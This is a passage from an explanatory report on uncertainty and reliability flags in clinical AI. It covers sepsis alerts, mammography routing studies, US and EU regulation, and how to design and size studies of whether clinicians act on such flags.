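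The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients. The other site, which takes the most complex cases, had no significant change. Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months because both sites used COMPOSER. They also did not study whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

One possible explanation for the benefit is that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical severity, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if she suspected no infection. However, nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked sickest, who would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

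Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study cannot show that the indeterminate label helped, because the hospital introduced the risk score, the label, the nurse alert and staff training together. Fewer false alarms may have made nurses more willing to act, but a model without the label might have done just as well. The label may also have done some harm, because an hour labelled indeterminate produced no alert, just like an hour with a low score, and a nurse who relied on alerts would have treated the two alike.

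### Sending uncertain scores to a language model

A newer version sends doubtful cases to a second model. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, kept COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar data and added a rule based on the risk score:

| COMPOSER score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No alert |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | A language model reads the patient's notes |
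| Above 0.75 | Alert to the nurse |

The team chose the middle range because few alerts there were right, and a higher score within the range hardly raised the chance that an alert was right. The language model, Mixtral, looks for about 50 signs and symptoms in the notes, running three times for each one and taking the majority answer. A separate calculator then ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

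In a test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, 25.1% of alerts were correct with COMPOSER alone, compared with 58.2% with COMPOSER and Mixtral together. Both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. Dividing the work between the models seems to matter, because when the team asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis, in an earlier set of patients, the system detected only 34.4% of cases.

The 58.2% is probably too high, because the scoring rule was uneven. The team counted an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis and it ranked among the top five conditions, but counted a false alarm only if the patient did not have sepsis and it ranked first. A nurse would also see the false alerts in which sepsis ranked second to fifth.

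Some false alarms may still have been useful. Two doctors reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert occurred. The results show that a second model can sort doubtful cases better than the risk score alone. They do not show whether patients benefit, because the system ran in silent mode and no nurse or doctor saw an alert during the test.

### Letting software read the mammograms it is certain about

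Routing could save more work in breast screening, where nearly every woman is healthy and many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues simulated this in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), using 41,469 exams from Utrecht in the Netherlands. The software gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. When the uncertainty was low, the software alone determined whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam.

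According to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025), researchers tested eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of the image. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50%, so this measure amounts to the simple baseline of flagging predictions near the middle of the scale, applied to one region of the breast.

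The team chose the cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives these results:

| | Two radiologists read every exam | Software reads the exams it is certain about |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
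| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The uncertainty score identified the harder exams. The software's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where its prediction was classed as certain and 0.87 on the rest. In the first group, it found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists. That group included fewer than 80 cancers, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

Like Google's CoDoC study, the simulation reuses radiologists' past decisions, so it cannot show how they would read exams they knew the software had rated uncertain. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams.

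Old records also cannot fully show what would have happened if women flagged only by the software had been recalled. These women had no follow-up tests at the time, so an early cancer could have gone unnoticed. The exact savings may also not apply elsewhere. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

Under this system, the software alone would decide 19% of the recalls. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the exams that the software would recall. These amount to about 4.5 per 1,000 exams, so the share that radiologists read would rise only from 61.9% to about 62.4%. The review would protect women from unnecessary recalls, but it would not catch cancers that the software confidently missed.

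### What German radiologists did with the labels

The PRAIM study tested a more cautious kind of routing in Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and at least one of them used the AI software for 260,739 of the women.

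The software tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious, it showed a "safety net" warning, but only if the radiologist had judged the exam normal. The warning marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep her decision. The software left the exams in between unlabelled because it was not confident about them.

| Label | Exams in the AI group | Median reading time |
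|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 154,891 (59.4%) | 16 seconds |
| None | About 101,900 (39.1%) | 30 seconds |
| Safety net | 3,959 (1.5%) | 99 seconds |

Radiologists accepted the "normal" tag in about 95% of cases. They sent the other 8,032 exams to a consensus conference, where several radiologists discuss a suspicious finding, and recalled 1,905 of these women. The high acceptance rate doesn't show that the tag persuaded them, because the share of "normal" exams sent to a conference was almost the same in the control group (5.1%), where neither radiologist used the AI software to report the exam, as in the AI group (5.2%). The tag seems to have affected how long radiologists looked at an exam more than how often they raised a concern.

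Radiologists were much less willing to accept the safety net's warnings. It flagged 2,233 exams that a radiologist had judged normal, and radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of them (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

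After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were about the same. The safety net could account for most of the increase, since the 204 cancers attributed to it among 260,739 women amount to 0.8 per 1,000. But German screening uses two independent readings, so the second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway.

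The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software, and some chose after seeing the tag. They read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer, where they could read them in quick succession, and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images together. As a result, the control group contained more of the suspicious exams, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Their results held up under several other methods, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

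Radiologists used the reliability label to organise their work without being instructed to in the study. A hospital that adds such a label should expect clinicians to route cases by it, even if the official procedure does not require it.

### Errors made with confidence

Routing works only if the confident predictions are nearly always right, because they get the least checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the software was wrong on 60 of the 800 unflagged cases. If clinicians reviewing those cases would have caught 40% of the errors, removing the review lets 24 more errors through. The hospital avoids 800 reviews, or about 33 for each extra error.

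In the Dutch simulation, the proposed system would have missed only one cancer found at screening because the software rated the exam as low risk and classed that rating as certain. The patient was a 52-year-old woman whose small calcium deposits turned out to be an early, non-invasive cancer. One radiologist judged the exam normal, the other thought it suspicious, and a further review led to her recall. Under the proposed system, no radiologist would have seen the image. The exam's uncertainty score was 0.57 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. By the usual entropy formula, that corresponds to about a 13% probability of cancer, so a "certain" rating did not mean that cancer was almost ruled out.

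In PRAIM, the software tagged 154,891 exams in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. That is one cancer for every 7,700 exams, compared with one for every 64 among the other exams. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had not read the "normal" exams at all, they would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

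In the AI group, this would have missed those 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women without a cancer diagnosis from a recall. Many programmes might accept that trade-off, especially if they used the saved time on harder exams. But the calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found. If the software and both radiologists missed a cancer, it will appear only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

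The count of 20 cancers may also be too low, because the tag could have made radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" exams in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in sixteen. The groups also differed in other ways, and some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag before switching viewers. Still, automation bias would produce this pattern, and radiologists have little time to notice an error in a 16-second reading.

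COMPOSER's missed cases show the same problem in a hospital. It gave no warning during the relevant period for 4% to 10% of patients with sepsis, depending on the test group. It labelled every hour indeterminate for only about 1% of patients with sepsis, so most of those it missed must have had at least one hour in which their data looked familiar enough to avoid that label and their risk looked low.

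One safeguard is to let a prediction skip human review only if the predicted risk is far from the threshold and the patient's data resemble the training data. The Dutch uncertainty score is calculated only from the predicted probability, so it may not flag images from a new scanner that the software misclassifies with high confidence. In the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues, a change of scanner raised the error rate above its target. A check for unfamiliar data, like COMPOSER's, could send images from a new scanner to radiologists.

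Auditing a random sample of confident cases is another safeguard, but it catches common errors much better than rare ones. If a screening programme rereads 1,000 "normal" mammograms, it should expect to find about 0.1 cancers, so even a tenfold increase in missed cancers could go unnoticed. The programme also has to count the cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women the software had cleared. This takes years, and the software may change in that time. In PRAIM, the vendor updated the models three times in 20 months. A hospital can audit sepsis predictions much sooner, because it usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis.

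### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices and exempts the rest. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026, explains what qualifies for the exemption. One condition is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves. To make this possible, FDA recommends that the software show "knowns/unknowns" about the individual patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This warns clinicians about a particular case, but only about problems with the inputs.

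Neither COMPOSER nor mammography software is likely to qualify for this exemption. FDA treats software that analyses medical images as a device. The same applies to software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA published in January 2025, recommends that the labelling of AI-enabled devices give confidence intervals for measures such as sensitivity and AUROC, report performance in important patient groups and list known limitations. It also recommends that, if missing inputs can prevent the system from producing a result, the labelling explain the effect on performance. The confidence intervals describe the device's average performance, so a manufacturer can provide them without estimating how reliable any one patient's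 prediction is.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. It does not specifically require a reliability estimate for each prediction. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A screening programme that plans to let software clear mammograms alone will have to explain how someone can override a result when no radiologist has read the images.

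## Designing a study of whether clinicians act on the estimate

A hospital can find out how its own clinicians will respond to its reliability estimate by first running a vignette study, in which clinicians make decisions about written or recorded cases, and then gradually introducing the estimate for real patients. It cannot rely on published experiments to predict the response, because its model, display and error rate will all differ from those studied.

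### What counts as acting

A clinician acts on a reliability flag if she does something different because of it. She might change her decision, order another test, ask a colleague or take longer over the case. A study should record all four, because counting only reversed decisions can miss most of the response. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022), Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi showed 157 British GPs an algorithm's estimate of bowel cancer risk for 20 written cases each. The GPs changed their inclination to refer, rated on a five-point scale, 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

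When clinicians give probabilities, the team can measure partial changes with the "weight of advice", one of the measures in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025):

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI prediction − first estimate)

A doctor who raises their estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing a prediction of 60% has given the prediction a weight of 0.25. If clinicians act on the flag, they should give flagged predictions less weight than the rest.

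Decision time is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. A clinician may take longer because they are checking carefully or because they are confused, so the team should also record what the clinician looked at, such as an earlier scan.

### Why trust and accuracy are poor substitutes

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system are only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the system's advice.

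Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions. They point out that accuracy alone does not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately, and they recommend two measures for cases where the person and the AI system initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switched to the system's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the system's advice was wrong.

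A study that measures only accuracy can miss how clinicians respond to advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Accuracy rose by 1 percentage point. When the dermatologists were initially wrong and the system was right, they adopted the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were initially right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They rarely changed their minds in either situation, and they followed wrong advice more often (14%) than right advice (10%), so the 86% is not evidence of good judgement.

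The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, which raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

### Counting four kinds of prediction

To study a reliability flag, the team has to sort predictions by whether they were right and whether they were flagged, which makes four cells. The table uses the 1,000 yes-or-no predictions from the section on testing, of which 150 were wrong and 200 were flagged. The clinicians' behaviour is invented, and for wrong predictions it matches the earlier example in which a missing flag reassured them. A right decision means accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one.

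| Prediction | Number | Right decisions, flag hidden | Right decisions, flag shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, not flagged | 740 | 666 (90%) | 681 (92%) | +15 |
| Right, flagged | 110 | 99 (90%) | 69 (63%) | −30 |
| Wrong, flagged | 90 | 36 (40%) | 63 (70%) | +27 |
| Wrong, not flagged | 60 | 24 (40%) | 12 (20%) | −12 |
| All | 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 825 (82.5%) | 0 |

Accuracy is the same with and without the flag, although clinicians changed their behaviour in every cell. A simple measure of appropriate reliance detects the change:

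appropriate reliance = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

A clinician who accepts every prediction, or rejects every one, scores zero. One who accepts every right prediction and no wrong ones scores 100 points. In the example, clinicians accepted 90% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones when the flag was hidden, a score of 30 points. When they could see the flag, they accepted 88% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, a score of 38 points.

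Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each mistake does. With the flag, clinicians accepted 15 fewer wrong predictions but rejected 15 more correct ones. If the model had correctly predicted sepsis in most of those 15 rejected cases, the flag harmed patients. The team should also split each cell by whether the model predicted disease.

The overall score can also hide a problem. Among unflagged predictions, appropriate reliance fell from 30 points to 12 because clinicians accepted 80% of the unflagged errors. In a real study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points but did not improve detection of errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The team should report all four cells next to any summary score.

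### Four groups of clinicians

The study needs four groups, and a computer should assign clinicians to them at random:

| Group | What clinicians see | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case | Shows how well clinicians do alone on the cases the flag would mark |
| Prediction alone | The case and the prediction | Shows what the prediction does without the flag |
| Real flag | The case, the prediction and the flag | Shows what the hospital plans to introduce |
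| Shuffled flag | The same, with as many flags assigned to cases at random | Shows what flags do when they carry no information |

The accuracy of clinicians working without AI sets an upper limit on what a flag can achieve by making people ignore a prediction. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing people a model's confidence made their trust follow that confidence more closely but did not make their decisions more accurate. A likely reason is that people also found the low-confidence cases hard. If clinicians without AI do badly on flagged cases, the hospital should link the flag to a further test or a second opinion.

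The first three groups are fairly standard, and *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) used them with 445 members of the public. The shuffled flag is rarer, but the study needs it because almost any change to the screen can alter decisions. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. Doctors also respond to framing. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians diagnostic advice from ChatGPT and varied only the statements and prompts about who was responsible for the decision. Accuracy was 72% with the best version and 59% in the control group.

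If the shuffled flag also marks 200 of the 1,000 predictions, it will by chance mark about 30 of the 150 errors and 170 correct predictions. If clinicians respond to these flags as they did to the real ones, they will accept 86% of correct predictions and 70% of wrong ones, and the score will be 16 points. The score was 30 without flags and 38 with real ones. Displaying flags therefore lowers the score by 14 points, and the information in the real flags raises it by 22. If the real and shuffled flags gave the same score, the real flags would only have changed how cautious clinicians were.

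A team should use shuffled flags only on past or invented cases, and explain the shuffling to participants afterwards. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) similarly paired statements with confidence levels at random in a lie-detection experiment. Clinicians should not learn the right answers during the study, or those who see shuffled flags may work out that the flags are useless. *Learning to Trust* (2026) did give feedback after every judgement, to test whether people could learn to correct for misleading confidence.

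The choice of cases can make a good flag useless in a study. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) balanced 16 cases across right and wrong predictions and high and low confidence. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but if all four groups are the same size, flagged predictions are wrong no more often than the others. A better method is to include extra errors while keeping the same flag rates for wrong and right predictions as in the hospital. In the example, the flag marks 60% of wrong predictions and 13% of right ones, so a set of 40 cases could have 10 wrong predictions, six of them flagged, and 30 right ones, four of them flagged. To estimate the effect on overall accuracy, the team then weights the results from each group by its share of predictions in the hospital.

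### How many clinicians the study needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong predictions from 50% to 40%. The starting figure is the rate in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, where participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two proportions:

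n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, each group needs 385 decisions about wrong predictions.

That would be enough if 385 different clinicians made one decision each. Decisions by the same clinician resemble one another, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little, so ten decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of ten people. The correction is the design effect:

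design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of wrong predictions each clinician judges. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one clinician's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different clinicians, and 1 if they are identical. Kostopoulou and colleagues estimated an ICC of 0.088 from pilot data, while researchers planning an American trial assume 0.25. With ten wrong predictions per clinician and an ICC of 0.25, the design effect is 3.25. Each group then needs about 1,251 decisions (385 × 3.25), which requires 126 clinicians.

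| Wrong predictions per clinician | Clinicians per group, ICC 0.088 | Clinicians per group, ICC 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 154 |
| 10 | 69 | 126 |
| 20 | 52 | 111 |

At the higher ICC, doubling each clinician's cases from 10 to 20 reduces the number of clinicians needed by only 15 per group. Four groups of 126 make 504 clinicians, more than most hospitals could recruit alone. A smaller hospital could join with others, or show each clinician several displays in random order. The second option needs fewer clinicians because each serves as their own comparison, but a display seen early may influence later decisions. The team also has to recruit extra clinicians to cover dropouts. It needs a stricter significance level if it tests the real flag against both the prediction alone and the shuffled flag.

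The formula treats the cases as fixed, so adding clinicians cannot make up for having too few cases. The pharmacist trial, for example, had only two images in which the network approved a wrong drug. To cover more cases, a team could prepare 60 wrong predictions and give each clinician ten of them at random.

The team also needs enough decisions about right predictions to detect general caution. To rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points from 90%, the study needs about 145 clinicians per group if each sees ten right predictions and the ICC is 0.25. If each sees 30 right predictions, as in the set of 40 cases, it needs about 123 per group.

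### A registered trial of intervals

The planned American trial, registered as NCT07457840, comes close to this design. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each judge eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. For each case, they read the patient's history and give a probability for each of five diagnoses. They then see a simulated AI prediction, revise their probabilities, and choose and rank tests and treatments. The trial can therefore detect when a clinician responds by ordering a test.

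The trial compares two ways of presenting a prediction, each with and without a 95% interval:

| | No interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's own probability | Two cases | Two cases |
| Clinician's probability, updated by the AI system | Two cases | Two cases |

Half of the predictions shown to each clinician are deliberately misleading, and the researchers balance these across the four formats. In the updated version, software multiplies the odds from the clinician's first estimate by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the AI system's evidence favours the diagnosis. In the example in Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, a copy of the registry entry, the estimate rises from 45% to 72%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.1.

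This calculation would stop clinicians from giving the AI system too little weight, but it could count shared evidence twice, which is the other mistake Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists. For example, the registry's example of a standard prediction lists pain radiating to the left arm among its key factors, and a clinician would already have used that symptom in her first estimate.

The intervals in the trial are also better than real ones, because their width separates accurate predictions from misleading ones almost perfectly. They extend about 12 to 15 points either side of an accurate prediction and 18 to 23 points either side of a misleading one. If clinicians don't benefit from these intervals, real ones are unlikely to help, but a benefit in the trial may not carry over to a hospital. The trial has no intervals of random width, so it will be harder to tell whether clinicians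 used the width or became more cautious when they saw any interval.

The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy over all cases, which could hide a harmful effect because half the predictions in the trial are misleading. Suppose intervals make clinicians 10 percentage points less likely to accept any prediction, and that rejecting a misleading prediction always leads to the right diagnosis and rejecting a correct one to a wrong diagnosis. The gains and losses would cancel out in the trial, but in a hospital where 15% of predictions are wrong, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by 7 percentage points.

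The researchers plan to analyse how the formats work with misleading predictions, but as a secondary question. The stated power of about 86% applies to accuracy over all cases. Only 400 decisions will involve misleading predictions, 200 with an interval and 200 without. By the formula above, adjusted for clinicians serving as their own comparison, the trial has about a 60% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point fall in how often clinicians accept misleading predictions.

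The registry entry, last updated on March 9, 2026, lists the study as not yet recruiting, with completion planned for December 2026. No results have appeared.

### What written cases leave out

Clinicians in a vignette study have one task and few interruptions, and a time limit only crudely imitates a real workload. In the pilot study with nurses, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 51% of wrong recommendations and those without a limit accepted 49%, but the two groups also judged different cases.

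Rejecting an AI tool's advice has no consequences in a vignette study, but on a ward it takes work and may carry a risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, although an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the patient comes to harm. Clinicians may therefore accept more wrong predictions in practice than in a vignette study.

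Errors are also much more common in most experiments than in practice. Clinicians stay alert when they see ten errors in an hour, but may stop looking for errors when they see one every few weeks. They can also start to ignore flags if most flagged predictions turn out to be right. These changes take months, so an hour-long experiment cannot measure them.

### Logs and a stepped rollout

Hospital records can show these changes if the software logs, for each prediction, the predicted risk, the reliability estimate, whether the clinician opened the screen that displayed them, and the orders, referrals and treatment decisions that followed, with times. Before showing any flags, the hospital should run the software silently for about two months to measure how often clinicians already order tests or ask for help when a prediction would have been flagged.

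The log does not contain the right answer for each case, and outcomes are an imperfect guide to it once doctors act on the predictions. Reviewers who cannot see the prediction or the flag should therefore judge the right answer for a random sample of cases from each of the four cells.

In a stepped rollout, wards start showing the flag at different times, in random order. Suppose eight wards log predictions silently for two months, then two more switch on the flag at the start of each of months 3, 5, 7 and 9. In month 6, four wards have the flag and four do not, so the hospital can compare them in the same season. The before-and-after study of COMPOSER had no such comparison. By the end of month 10, the first two wards have used the flag for eight months and the last two for two months. If clinicians on the first two wards now order fewer extra tests for flagged patients than they did at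 the start, while those on the newest wards respond strongly, the flag is probably losing its effect.

Patients on the same ward are treated by the same staff with similar habits, so a rollout needs its own correction for clustering. With 200 wrong predictions per ward and an ICC between wards of only 0.02, the basic design effect is about 5. Eight wards may be too few to detect a 10-point change, although comparing each ward with its own earlier months helps.

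Randomised trials in live care are feasible. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports one from June 2026, in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. A hospital testing a reliability flag should expect similar difficulty showing an effect on patient outcomes, because the flag can help only the few patients whose prediction was wrong and whose clinician would otherwise have followed it. In the example with 1,000 predictions, clinicians accepted 15 fewer wrong ones, and not all of those would have harmed a patient. Clinicians' decisions are therefore the more practical main outcome, and deaths and missed diagnoses can serve as safety checks.
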